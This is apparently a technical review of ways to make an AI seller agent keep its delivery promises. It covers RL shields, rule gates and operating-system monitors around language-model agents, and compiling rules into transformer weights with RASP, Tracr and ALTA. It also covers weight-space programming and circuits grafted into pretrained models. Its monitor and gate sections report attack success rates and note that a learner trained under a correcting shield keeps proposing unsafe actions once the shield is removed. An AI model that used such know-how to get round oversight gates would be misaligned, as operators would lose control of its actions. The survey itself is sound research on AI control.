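Suppose the policy sells a part that the supplier needs five days to send. Taking the order breaks no rule at that moment, but it makes the two-day promise impossible to keep. The code should block the sale, which requires it to work out what could happen later.

Researchers solved a version of this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) combines a safety property and a rough model of the environment into a game. At each turn, the environment produces an observation and the system picks an action. An algorithm finds every state from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield then blocks exactly the actions that could lead out of these states.

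One example is a tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out. The controller must keep every valve setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds at full inflow with no outflow could add 6 litres. Within such limits, the learner can look for the way to keep the water warm that uses the least energy. Even this small problem produces a game with 602 states.

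A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can correct the learner's unsafe choices. It doesn't depend on how the learner works inside, so the idea carries over to language models. But Alshiekh and colleagues warn that a shield that corrects choices has to stay on after training. If the learner receives the normal reward for a corrected action, it has no reason to stop proposing unsafe ones, and even if the designers penalize each unsafe proposal, the final policy may still make some. A seller agent trained with a shield may therefore be no more honest than any other once someone removes the shield.

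The shield's guarantee also depends on the model of the environment. The algorithm counts any event that contradicts the model as a win for the system, so the shield gives no protection when such an event occurs. An engineer can measure the maximum inflow of a water tank. The shop's owner would need a similar limit on how late a supplier can be. That limit is harder to get, so the owner may have to use a cruder rule, such as selling only what is on the shelf.

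### Gates around language-model agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient isn't a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, have the language model reconsider, or run a predefined action. The triggering event can be the agent declaring its task finished, so the owner could write a rule that runs a predefined action to ship any overdue orders whenever the policy tries to end its working day.

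In one experiment, the agent controlled a robot arm and received harmless instructions and dangerous ones, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, it carried out 78.57% of the dangerous tasks in the worst of ten categories. With rules, it carried out none in any category, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. In a separate test on risky programs, the rules caught over 90% of unsafe runs, and the checks took milliseconds.

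Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in their tests, so the zero shows only that code reliably enforces a rule that somebody thought of. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules for the robot, they caught 70.96% of the hazards. Newer models would probably miss fewer. The hand-written rules also raised false alarms. In one category of risky code, they flagged all 24 programs that the agent tried to run, and all 24 turned out to be harmless on inspection.

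*Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that a reference monitor named PCAS also raised compliance with policies from 48% to 93% across frontier models, with no violations in the runs it monitored. A gate can also make an agent more successful at its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases in which blocking a forbidden action helped because the action would have silently corrupted a record and made the task impossible to complete. In the shop, a gate that stops the learned policy from selling the same part twice would help in the same way.

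Enforcing a rule with a gate has more drawbacks when the rule depends on a judgement that ordinary code can't make, such as whether an email contains private information. Ray tested gates that used a language model as the judge. Without a gate, attacks succeeded in 4.7% of 949 episodes, and the agent completed its task in 25.4%. A judge with 3 billion parameters cut successful attacks to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell to 18.0%. A judge with 7 billion parameters blocked 12% of calls and reduced task success only slightly, but successful attacks fell only to 3.2%, a drop that could have been chance. Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In a paired comparison of 389 tasks, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks, but 5 attacks that had failed without it succeeded. Developers therefore have to test a gate together with the policy whose calls it checks.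 The seller's rule avoids most of these problems as long as `paid` and `cancelled` come from bank and order records.

Gates on tool calls are also weak when one of the tools is a command line, because an agent can do almost anything through it. *Tether* (2026) describes a monitor that records the requests programs make to the operating system, infers from them what the agent is doing, and applies policies whose safety conditions the researchers proved in Lean. On two coding benchmarks it caught every violation and raised false alarms in 2.3% to 5.0% of cases, though these figures cover only runs whose actions it could model. *ActPlane* (2026) presents a system that compiles short, readable rules into checks inside the operating system. One such rule stops any attempt to commit new code unless the tests have passed. Shops that divide their work among several agents need rules that cover all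 of them, because one agent may take the payment and another handle the parcels. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor, FORGE, that can follow such connections between agents.

All these guarantees depend on the rule being right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that systems that turn written policies into formal rules usually have a language model do the translation and don't check the result. A rule as short as the seller's is better written by hand.

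### Outside the network or inside it

The owner could instead compile the rule into weights and join them to the policy. For a buyer who wants to inspect the rule, code is clearly better, because she can read the gate and the hourly loop in a few minutes. To check compiled weights, she would need the source program and the compiler. She would have to repeat the compilation, compare the numbers, and then find out how the host model uses them.

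Speed hardly matters for the spare-part seller, because a check that takes milliseconds is negligible next to a call to a large model. Compiled weights avoid the call to code outside the network, which could be useful for a rule that has to apply at every token. But the network usually has to run those weights on every token, including the many that have nothing to do with payments.

Code is also easy to separate from the policy, so the owner can correct a mistake in the gate or replace the network without changing the other. But the owner can delete the gate just as easily, and the buyer may not trust the owner. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) considers commitments that run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, so that no single party can quietly change the code. On a blockchain, though, whoever orders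 the transactions can look at other people's pending trades and insert their own just ahead of them. A blockchain also can't detect whether a parcel has left the warehouse, so somebody has to report it truthfully.

Compiling the rule into the weights has an advantage when someone copies the model, because the copy includes the rule but not the gate. This would matter to a company that publishes its weights, or to a buyer who runs a copy of the seller to predict what it will do. However, the copied rule may no longer control the output, particularly if the new owner trains the model further.

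In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) discuss an earlier design in which hand-written rules decided when a language model should hand over to a compiled module. They question whether this has any advantage over running external code. The objection seems right for the seller. If ordinary code has to recognise a paid order before it calls the module, the same code can ship the order, and the buyer has one less thing to check. Their method instead trains the model to carry out the algorithm internally, which they argue makes the system simpler to run and lets researchers read the algorithm's variables from the residual stream. The objection no longer holds if the network itself triggers the rule, because then no outside code has to decide when the rule applies.

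Even then, the weights alone can't ensure that the seller keeps its promise. A network computes only when some software runs it, so it can't start itself 36 hours after a payment, and a seller with compiled weights would still need the hourly loop. The compiled rule could make the policy more likely to propose the shipment, including in copies that run without the owner's gate.

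## Compiling the rule into transformer weights

### A language shaped like a transformer

To put the rule inside the network, a designer has to express it in steps that a transformer can carry out. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language that contains only such steps. A transformer works on all positions of a text at once, so a RASP variable holds one value for each position. For the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` is [h, e, l, l, o] and `indices` is [0, 1, 2, 3, 4].

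Elementwise operations make a new variable by treating each position separately. For example, `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], and `tokens == "l"` gives [false, false, true, true, false]. These operations correspond to a transformer's MLP layers, which also process each position separately.

RASP moves information between positions with two operations, `select` and `aggregate`. `select` compares two variables and records, for each position, which positions meet a condition. `aggregate` then averages a variable over those positions. For example, if the first position selects only itself, the second selects the first two, and the third selects all three, averaging the values 10, 20 and 30 gives 10, 15 and 20. Together, the two operations correspond to an attention head, one of several units in an attention layer that each compute their own weighted average. The record of selected positions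 corresponds to the attention weights, except that RASP gives all selected positions equal weight and the others none.

A RASP program can't repeat a step until some condition holds, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. This restriction lets a programmer work out from the code how many layers and heads are enough for a task. Weiss and colleagues tested these counts by training transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and the best network for each task reached between 96% and 100% accuracy. When they removed one of the two layers from the text-reversing network, average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. The same change barely reduced accuracy on sorting, because the smaller network had apparently learned a different method.

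### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues didn't compute the weights themselves. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that does. They wanted networks with a known mechanism, on which researchers could test tools for interpreting trained ones. Their running example, `frac_prevs`, computes at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
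prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr first builds a graph of which variables depend on which. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and `indices`. It then goes through the graph and lists every value that each variable could take. This is possible because the designer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length of the input. With at most three tokens, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The lists include every value that occurs, and sometimes extra values that never do.

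Each variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream, which no other variable may use anywhere in the network, so one component can't accidentally overwrite another's result. A categorical variable, such as the token at a position, takes one dimension per possible value, and exactly one of them holds a 1. A numerical variable, such as a fraction, takes a single dimension that holds the number.

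Tracr translates the operations one at a time. An elementwise operation on categories becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table. For an operation on numbers, the MLP approximates the function with straight segments fitted around the values on the list. A `select` and its `aggregate` become an attention head, whose matrix scores a pair of positions 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 before the softmax, so an unselected position gets about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ times the weight of a selected one.

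The softmax attention weights must sum to one, even when no position meets the condition. Tracr therefore requires a beginning-of-sequence token at the start of every input, and can give it a score higher than that of any unselected position but lower than that of any selected one.

Finally, Tracr arranges the components in layers, so that each comes after everything it depends on, and writes out the matrices. It places the components by a rule of thumb that sometimes produces more layers than necessary. The dimensions carry labels such as `is_x` throughout, so anyone with the compiler's output can look up what each number in the residual stream represents.

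For `frac_prevs`, the resulting model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including its positions and a constant, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Only one attention head and one MLP change the residual stream. The layers have to alternate between attention and MLP, starting with attention, so the model also contains an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end that change nothing.

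### The pledge rule, token by token

Suppose the shop's software writes a special PLEDGE token into the seller's text whenever a payment arrives and the seller owes the buyer a part. Writing that token is the grounding step. The commitment rule is then "deliver if a PLEDGE token has appeared", which takes one line more than `frac_prevs`:

```
is_pledge = (tokens == "PLEDGE")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
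share = aggregate(so_far, is_pledge)
deliver = (share > 0)
```

Weiss and colleagues use the same "above zero" test in a program for checking brackets, where it finds out whether there were ever more closing brackets than opening ones. In the compiled network, the last line can go into the MLP that `frac_prevs` leaves idle. The rule therefore needs one attention head, two MLPs and at least one more dimension, for `deliver`. For the four tokens "hi PLEDGE any news", the variables have these values:

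| Variable | hi | PLEDGE | any | news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_pledge` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `share` | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| `deliver` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At "any", for instance, the head averages 0, 1 and 0. This average shrinks as the conversation goes on but never returns to zero, so `deliver` stays at 1.

The last MLP must separate zero from the smallest positive share, which is 1/4 for inputs of up to four tokens. Two units are enough, each of which replaces negative numbers with zero:

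deliver = 8 · max(0, share − 1/16) − 8 · max(0, share − 3/16)

When the share is 0, both terms are 0. When it is 1/4, the result is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and it stays at 1 for larger shares because both terms grow equally. Between 1/16 and 3/16 the result is between 0 and 1, but the share never falls in that range in a four-token text. If someone reused these weights for a ten-token text with one pledge, the share could fall to 1/10 and `deliver` would be 0.3, a value the program doesn't define. Recompiling for a longer maximum length fixes this, but in a conversation of 100,000 tokens the MLP would have to distinguish 0 from 0.00001.

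A better program avoids the problem. Tracr can also compile for causal attention, in which each position sees only itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. The head can then select the PLEDGE tokens directly:

```
pledges = select(tokens, "PLEDGE", ==)
deliver = aggregate(pledges, is_pledge)
```

If there has been a pledge, the head averages only ones and returns 1, however long the text is. If there hasn't, it attends to the beginning-of-sequence token, where `is_pledge` is 0, and returns 0. The two programs implement the same rule, and a buyer who read only the source might not notice that one of them tolerates much more numerical error.

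Known weights also make testing easier. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) used Tracr to compile two programs that detect the letter pair "ab" in different ways, then compared them on all 30 sequences of one to four letters from a two-letter alphabet. The programs agreed at every position. Thirty tests also cover the pledge rule for texts of up to four tokens, even though a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁸ four-token texts. The lookup table for `is_pledge` treats every token other than PLEDGE alike, which anyone can confirm by reading the table, so only the patterns of "PLEDGE" and "other" need testing. Nobody can make that reduction for an ordinary trained network, where any token might have its own effect.

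### What Tracr can't express

The lists of possible values restrict what a rule can refer to, because attention heads in Tracr can match only categorical variables. If a rule has to match a payment to an invoice by amount, and amounts range from 0.00 to 100.00 in whole cents, the amount takes 10,001 dimensions, one for each possible value.

Conditions inside a `select` are also hard to combine. Suppose a head should select the positions that meet condition A or condition B. Adding the two scores fails because a position that meets both conditions scores 200, while a position that meets only one scores 100. After the softmax, the first gets almost all the weight, although both should count equally. Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, no attention matrix of this kind can implement "or". The programmer can instead combine the two variables into one whose values are pairs,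 but two variables with 100 values each then become one with 10,000.

RASP programs produce definite outputs, whereas a language model produces probabilities for the next token. Many circuits found in trained models work by making some tokens more likely and others less. The pledge program can set `deliver` to 1, but RASP has no way to express "make the shipping call much more likely". Someone has to decide separately how that 1 should affect the host model's logits.

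Tracr also wastes space, because each variable keeps its dimensions in every layer, even after its last use. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled models therefore have much wider residual streams than ordinary transformers doing similar work. For C-RASP, a relative of RASP that works by counting, *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) gives twice the number of program variables, plus a constant, as a sufficient width. It adds that nearly orthogonal vectors might need less.

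Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. For `frac_prevs`, this reduced 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. A compressed sorting program also gave almost perfect answers, but its layers no longer produced the same intermediate results as the uncompressed model's. It apparently encoded one variable as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each value. A seller that compressed its rule could still pass its old tests, but the source code and the labels might no longer describe what the weights do.

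All of this is on a very small scale. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes two collections of RASP programs, one of 121 and the other of 86. Lindner and colleagues think nobody will ever compile a full language model this way, but a hybrid agent needs only its commitment rule compiled.

Small, well-defined languages also allow checks that would be infeasible for a trained network. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents the first automatic method for verifying C-RASP programs. The method can test, for example, whether two programs accept the same inputs. Two shops could use such a tool to recognise that their rules are equivalent even after one had changed the wording, whereas CliqueBot defects when the wording differs.

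### Loops and shorter tables

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) addresses two of Tracr's weaknesses. Its language allows loops, because the compiler can produce a transformer that uses the same weights in every layer and runs until a stopping condition holds. One program checks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. In each layer, one more position combines its bit with its left neighbour's running result. The input [1, 0, 1] becomes [1, 1, 0] after two layers, and the final 0 means that the number of ones is even.

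A seller could use the same scheme to track whether it currently owes a part, with the answer switching on at each payment and off at each shipment. But the running result moves only one position per layer, so a text of 10,000 tokens would need 9,999 passes.

The other change concerns the MLPs. When a function depends on several variables, Tracr writes a table with an entry for every combination of their values. ALTA stores only the rules that change something. Suppose an agent keeps track of 30 yes-or-no facts about an order. A full table would have more than a billion rows, but the seller's promise depends on two of them and needs a single rule:

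deliver becomes 1 if pledged = 1 and cancelled = 0

One unit can compute this as max(0, pledged − cancelled), which is 1 exactly when pledged is 1 and cancelled is 0. Shaw and colleagues used such rules in a program for SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations, yet its MLPs need fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions. The compiled network got every example right, though the longest ones took up to 512 layers.

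ALTA comes with an interpreter that runs a program directly, without any network. If P is the program, C the compiler, I the interpreter and T the transformer, the compiler is meant to ensure that

T(x, C(P)) ≈ I(P, x) for every input x.

The interpreter and the compiled network can differ because of rounding, and their equivalence holds only for well-formed programs. If a program uses a value it never defined, the interpreter stops with an error, but the compiled network's behaviour is unspecified. ALTA, like Tracr, does not support probabilistic outputs. It also has limited support for arithmetic on numerical variables.

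The paper contains a good argument for compiling a rule instead of teaching it by example. When Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on the odd-or-even task with strings of up to 20 digits, the networks handled some longer strings but failed when a string had more ones than any in training. The compiled versions made no mistakes on strings of up to 40 digits. A seller trained on days with at most 20 orders might likewise make mistakes on a busier day.

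### Language models that write the weights

These compilers need someone to write the rule in RASP or ALTA first. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that a general-purpose language model can skip this step by reading a description of the task and writing the weights of a small network, with no training. They named the practice weight-space programming in a blog post that *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) dates to 2 November.

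Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the main experiments within days in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received the rules and source code of a simple version of the game Breakout and had to return a network with 20,486 weights in a single reply, without running any code. Its three networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The MIT team had reported 517 for Astra and 25 for a network of the same design after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning. Goworek and colleagues suspect that this baseline was badly tuned. Astra also did well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it wasn't reproducing a memorized network.

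These networks look more like Tracr's output than like trained networks. The original Breakout network had only 815 nonzero weights, many so large that the units worked as on-off switches. Models also learned to write good game strategies in Python about one generation before they could write them as weights. On handwritten digit recognition, for which nobody has a short program, Astra's networks averaged 49.6% accuracy, while comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82%.

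The seller's rule is a short program, so it falls on the favourable side of this divide. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude agents write small transformers for 13 tasks with known algorithms, such as multiplication and sorting. The agents could test and revise their networks 30 to 50 times, but not train them. In all 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5, the network answered all 2,000 new examples correctly. Another session rebuilt each network from a description of at most 200 words, and the rebuilt versions also scored 100%.

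Mehta and colleagues warn that a perfect score doesn't guarantee correct outputs on all inputs, and one of their own networks shows why. It finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger, 1,000 times in all. That is enough for the three-digit numbers in the test, but starting from 5,000 and 1, it would only get to 4,000 and 1.

In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) gave language models the source code of 20 unpublished games and asked them to write players for levels they hadn't seen. With a fixed network design of about 57,000 weights, the best model's networks won 56% of episodes, while Python programs by the four strongest models won 97% to 100%. When the models could design their own architectures, networks by the same four won 68% to 90%. A designer who already has a working program therefore loses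 reliability by asking a model to write weights instead. Lehmann points out that exact compilers start from a formal rule language, whereas these models also had to invent the strategy, and their output isn't guaranteed to be correct.

A compiler allows one correctness argument to cover every program and every input. An expert can check once that Tracr's building blocks work and that separate dimensions keep them from interfering, and that result then applies to every compiled rule. Compilers can still have bugs. Lindner and colleagues, for example, thank a reader for finding a mistake in how an earlier draft combined two selection conditions with "and". The reader could find it because the method was written down, and one correction fixes it for everyone. A language model that writes weights follows no fixed method, so each network it produces needs separate evidence that it is correct.

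The buyer also can't check the weights by producing them again, as she could if a compiler had produced them. If she asks Astra again, she gets a different network, perhaps one that scores 307 where the last one scored 550. A mismatch therefore wouldn't be evidence that the seller had tampered with the weights.

Hardware can also affect a written network's decisions. When Lehmann switched the arithmetic to a faster, less precise format that some chips offer, 11 of the 60 written networks he tested made different decisions. The best networks lost most of their success when he changed their weights at random by only as much as the first step of further training would. When he asked three models for sturdier weights, two produced networks that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise, but the first training step on those networks was also larger and still ruined them.

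One way to recover a guarantee is to verify each network after a language model has written it. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) does this with Storm, a program that computes how likely a policy is to meet a formal requirement, given a complete model of the environment that includes the probability of every change of state. All 18 policies that two language models wrote for three small environments achieved the best possible probability at the first attempt. In another part of the study, repairing a policy on examples of correct actions raised its accuracy to 98.4%, but the policy no longer met the requirement. One round of feedback from Storm fixed this. A commitment rule can fail in the same way if someone tunes it for average accuracy. Storm's result holds only for the modelled environment, which for the shop would have to include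 suppliers, carriers and customers.

*WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight-space programming, suggests that it is still too difficult for a language model to write the pledge rule directly into the seller's network, which would be the obvious next step. The models it tested could write working control policies from scratch, but they could not patch large language models precisely enough to avoid serious side effects.

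### Small modules that nobody can read

In some recent systems, "compile" means something quite different. In *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026), the compiler is a trained language model. It reads a task description in plain English, such as "classify if this is urgent", and produces a 23-megabyte adapter. The adapter is a set of about 38.5 million numbers that modifies the weights of a small fixed model so that it performs that one task. Zhang and colleagues call the result a "learned parameter blob", and a person is unlikely to be able to read it.

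The system is useful for tasks that are hard to capture in exact rules. On Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, the small model with its adapters gave exactly the right answer 73.78% of the time, compared with 9.84% for the same model with only a prompt and 68.70% for a prompted model about 50 times its size. Each compiled program also includes readable text that restates the task, gives a few examples and goes into the prompt. But most of the behaviour seems to come from the adapter, given the 9.84% score without it, and nothing guarantees that the adapter does what the text describes.

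Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Harness*, compile instructions to an agent into something smaller still. They run a model with an instruction in its prompt, collect its correct answers, and train a small addition to the residual stream until the model behaves similarly without the instruction. After each layer, the addition changes the stream from x to

x + s · U φ(D x),

leaving out a constant. Here D reduces the vector to eight numbers, φ is a simple function, U expands the result again, and s sets the strength. The added parameters amount to 0.03% to 0.05% of the model. In eight of ten settings, this recovered at least half of the improvement that the written instruction had brought.

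Tracr's components also read from the residual stream and add to it, so the formulas look related, but the numbers in them are obtained differently. In the pledge module, a known procedure derived each weight from a line of source code, and the dimension that holds `deliver` means the same thing for every input. Li and colleagues obtained D and U by training on examples. If a seller used their method to compile "always ship paid orders", the buyer would see two tables of numbers per layer, which would look much the same if the instruction had been "ship paid orders under 5,000". Li and colleagues also found that harmful instructions compile just as faithfully as useful ones.

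The buyer therefore learns very little from a low parameter count. A compiled RASP rule may well take more space than a trained shift that does the same job, because it reserves so many dimensions, but she can still work out what it does. Another drawback of the trained shift as a commitment is that the operator can change its strength s while the agent is running, and can switch the behaviour off by setting s to zero.

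Adapters like those of Zhang and colleagues could still help in the grounding step, for example by recognising a cancellation in a badly spelled email, though their errors would add to the seller's leak rate.

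## Adding a compiled circuit to a pretrained model without training

### Why Tracr's weights don't fit a modern model

The compiled pledge rule works in a small network that Tracr builds for it. A seller would need the rule inside a language model that can already answer emails, and copying Tracr's matrices into such a model doesn't work. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) explains why and adds exact circuits to two pretrained models without further training.

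Normalisation causes the most trouble for a compiled circuit because it rescales the values the circuit reads. Before each attention or MLP layer, a modern transformer divides the residual stream by its root mean square, which is roughly the typical size of its entries. In Tracr's network, a 1 in the `deliver` dimension always arrives as a 1, but in a normalised model it arrives as 0.25 if the typical entry is 4 and as 0.02 if the typical entry is 50. A unit that checks whether the value is above one half then gives the wrong answer. The scale can differ more than 250-fold between tokens and layers, and it can't be determined when the circuit is compiled.

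The pledge rule's last MLP also subtracted the constants 1/16 and 3/16. Such constants are called biases, and many current models have none in their layers. Position encoding is another obstacle. Tracr gives every position its own dimension, so an attention head can look one up directly. IBM's Granite 4.2 3B instead rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, so a head responds to distances between tokens. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B uses ordinary attention in only 8 of its 32 layers. The other 24 use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running memory that each new token updates.

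Finally, Tracr reserves dimensions for each variable, but a trained model has no unused ones. Both of these models have 2,560 dimensions, and their learned features are spread across all of them. Sah tried clearing space in Granite by erasing the directions it used least. The circuit then answered 97.5% of arithmetic problems correctly, but Granite no longer worked as a language model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 14.3 to about 1,743.

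### Building beside the learned features

Sah therefore widens the residual stream, adding 1,140 dimensions to Granite and 2,555 to Qwen. The host's weights read and write only the original dimensions, and the circuit's weights use only the new ones. The circuit has access to the tokens in the text but not to the host's internal computation.

The two parts still share the normalisation step, which averages over all dimensions. Suppose the host has d dimensions and the circuit adds K that are nearly zero. The sum of squares stays about the same, but the model now divides it by d + K instead of d. The root mean square falls, and every normalised host signal becomes too large. To correct this, the compiler multiplies the host's normalisation weights by

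√(d / (d + K)),

which is √(2560/3700), or about 0.83, for Granite. When Sah left this factor out, Qwen's score on a set of school science questions fell from 92.7% to 38.5%.

Inside the circuit, each value is paired with a reference dimension that holds a known 1. Normalisation multiplies both by the same unknown factor λ, so the value x becomes λx and the reference becomes λ, but their ratio is still x. The reference also replaces the missing biases, because a unit can subtract 1/16 of the reference where Tracr would subtract 1/16.

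The circuit now has to divide, which MLP units don't do directly. In these models, a unit multiplies one weighted sum by a smooth gate applied to another. Granite and Qwen use the gate SiLU(s) = s / (1 + e⁻ˢ), for which

(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−eᵘr) · (−eᵘv) du = v / r,

where the integral runs over all real u and r is positive. Substituting t = eᵘr turns the left side into v/r times (12/π²) ∫ t/(eᵗ + 1) dt from zero to infinity, and that last integral is π²/12. With r = λ and v = λx, the result is x.

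A network can't compute an integral over all u, so Sah uses a row of units, each with a gate scale about 1.73 times the previous one. When λ changes, different units contribute most of the sum, but the total barely changes. In exact arithmetic, the spacing causes an error of less than one part in 150,000. A yes-or-no threshold takes two layers, because without biases the output of a single layer shrinks towards zero as λ does.

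The compiler combines many rotation frequencies in Granite's attention to fetch a value from a fixed number of tokens back. With only positive weights, the right position scores 1, but wrong ones score at least 0.61. Using some negative weights lowers the score of every wrong position within 1,024 tokens to −0.355 or less. If the right position holds nothing relevant, the head attends to a token with zero content. In Qwen, the compiler clears the memory of selected DeltaNet layers at every step and uses their short input window to fetch values from up to three tokens back. Chaining these layers extends this range to nine tokens.

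After the last layer, the circuit adds its own scores to the host's logits:

z = z_host + z_circuit

While the circuit has an answer to write, it raises the logit of the correct next token. Otherwise z_circuit is zero, and the host model generates text as before. Qwen needed an extra step because it uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score them, so the circuit's input signal for a digit would also raise that digit's score. To prevent this, Sah reads the output through pairs of dimensions with opposite signs, which cancel until the circuit writes to them.

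Adding the circuit uses no training examples. The compiler needs only the typical signal size at each layer, which is 81 numbers for Granite and 65 for Qwen. Estimating these sizes from the weights alone worked nearly as well.

### How accurately the circuits calculate

The arithmetic circuit adds, subtracts and multiplies signed whole numbers of up to six digits, with a limit on the size of products. Sah tested it on 1,200 problems and distinguished the digits the circuit wrote from the text as it stood after the host continued it.

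| Result | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the circuit | 15.67% | 47.33% |
| Circuit's own digits correct | 99.17% | 100% |
| Whole number correct after the host continues | 97.08% | 99.50% |
| Whole number correct and no decimals added | 90.75% | 99.50% |

In a separate test of 50 problems placed mid-sentence, Granite answered correctly and continued the sentence in 98% of cases, and Qwen did so in 100%. On 3,000 problems across eight formats, Granite answered 94.07% correctly and Qwen 96.60%.

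Sah also trained a small adapter for each model on 12,800 arithmetic examples. The adapted models scored 42.2% and 61.7%, and neither could continue a sentence after giving an answer. This comparison probably overstates the circuit's advantage. Unmodified Qwen scored 73.7% in the same set of experiments, so the training made it worse, and a better-tuned adapter might have done much better.

Removing or changing parts of the design showed which ones mattered. Adding extra dimensions without a circuit did not change accuracy. Replacing the row of gates with a single gate reduced accuracy to 8.3% on Granite and 20.0% on Qwen. Accuracy was 15.0% on Granite when the weights on the rotation frequencies were all positive, and 51.1% on Qwen when the DeltaNet layers kept their memory.

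The hosts kept their general ability. On 4,392 reasoning questions, Granite's score went from 56.47% to 56.92% and Qwen's from 66.14% to 66.37%. However, when Sah had each model continue 80 open-ended prompts for 48 tokens, Granite wrote exactly the same text as before in 40 cases and Qwen in 62. Small rounding differences can change a word, which then changes the text after it. A shop that adds a rule to a tested seller should therefore test the whole seller again.

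### A circuit that evaluates true-or-false conditions

The seller's promise depends on conditions, not multiplication, so the closest result is a second circuit that evaluates logical formulas. Each formula joins three truth values with AND, OR or XOR (exactly one of the two is true), and any value can have NOT before it. If the buyer has paid and has not cancelled, and the part is in stock, the designer could write the seller's rule for order 17 as "True AND NOT False AND True =", and the circuit would write "True".

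There are 2³ ways to choose the values, 2³ ways to place the NOTs and 3² ways to choose the operators, which makes 576 formulas. Sah tested all of them in three wordings, and with the circuit both models answered all 1,728 prompts correctly. These included 384 in which the second operator, AND, has to be applied before the first. Without the circuit, Granite answered 13.31% correctly. Qwen scored zero, but only because it began with an explanation and Sah checked only the first three tokens for an answer.

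The circuit needs 296 extra dimensions in Granite, finishes by layer 16 of 40, and compiles in less than a second. The exhaustive test covers every formula, though not every text that might surround one. This is an advantage over the arithmetic circuit, which can't be tested on every input.

The circuit evaluates only the words "True" and "False", so somebody still has to do the grounding. It also answers a formula regardless of who wrote it. In 8 of 40 prompts on each model, the host then wrote a new formula of its own, and the circuit answered that too. A customer could presumably get an answer by typing a suitable line into an email, so the PLEDGE token is safer if only the shop's software can write it.

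Writing "True" also does not ship anything by itself. If ordinary code has to turn the word into a call to the shipping tool, Vergara-Browne and Soto's doubt about whether a compiled module is any better than external code applies again. The graft would be more useful if the circuit wrote the shipping call directly. This seems feasible because the circuit can already write several digits in a row, but Sah did not build a version that does this.

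### When the circuit stays silent

A circuit is useful only if it doesn't insert numbers into ordinary conversation, so Sah tested both models on 11,134 prompts on which the circuits should do nothing. Sah counted a false trigger whenever a circuit changed any logit by more than 0.5, and neither model had any. About 5,000 of the prompts came from news articles, medical abstracts, code and similar sources. Most of the others were near misses, such as dates, web addresses, algebra and sums with decimals.

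Sah chose the categories of these prompts, so they aren't a random sample of what a model meets in use. If they were, zero false triggers in 11,134 prompts would put the false-trigger rate below about 0.03%. This result also depends on checks written for particular cases. An earlier Granite circuit fired on all 50 test prompts in which only the first number had a dollar sign, until Sah made the check symmetrical. Without the checks, false triggers rose to 27% on one set of prompts for Granite and 36% for Qwen.

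The same checks make the arithmetic circuit abstain on many ordinary inputs. It abstains on 12,345 + 678 because of the comma. It also abstains on prices with dollar signs, decimals, brackets, sums with more than one operator, and numbers of seven or more digits. It answers 888 + −25 only if a space separates the signs, because the tokenizer otherwise merges them into one token. The logical circuit abstains on formulas with four truth values.

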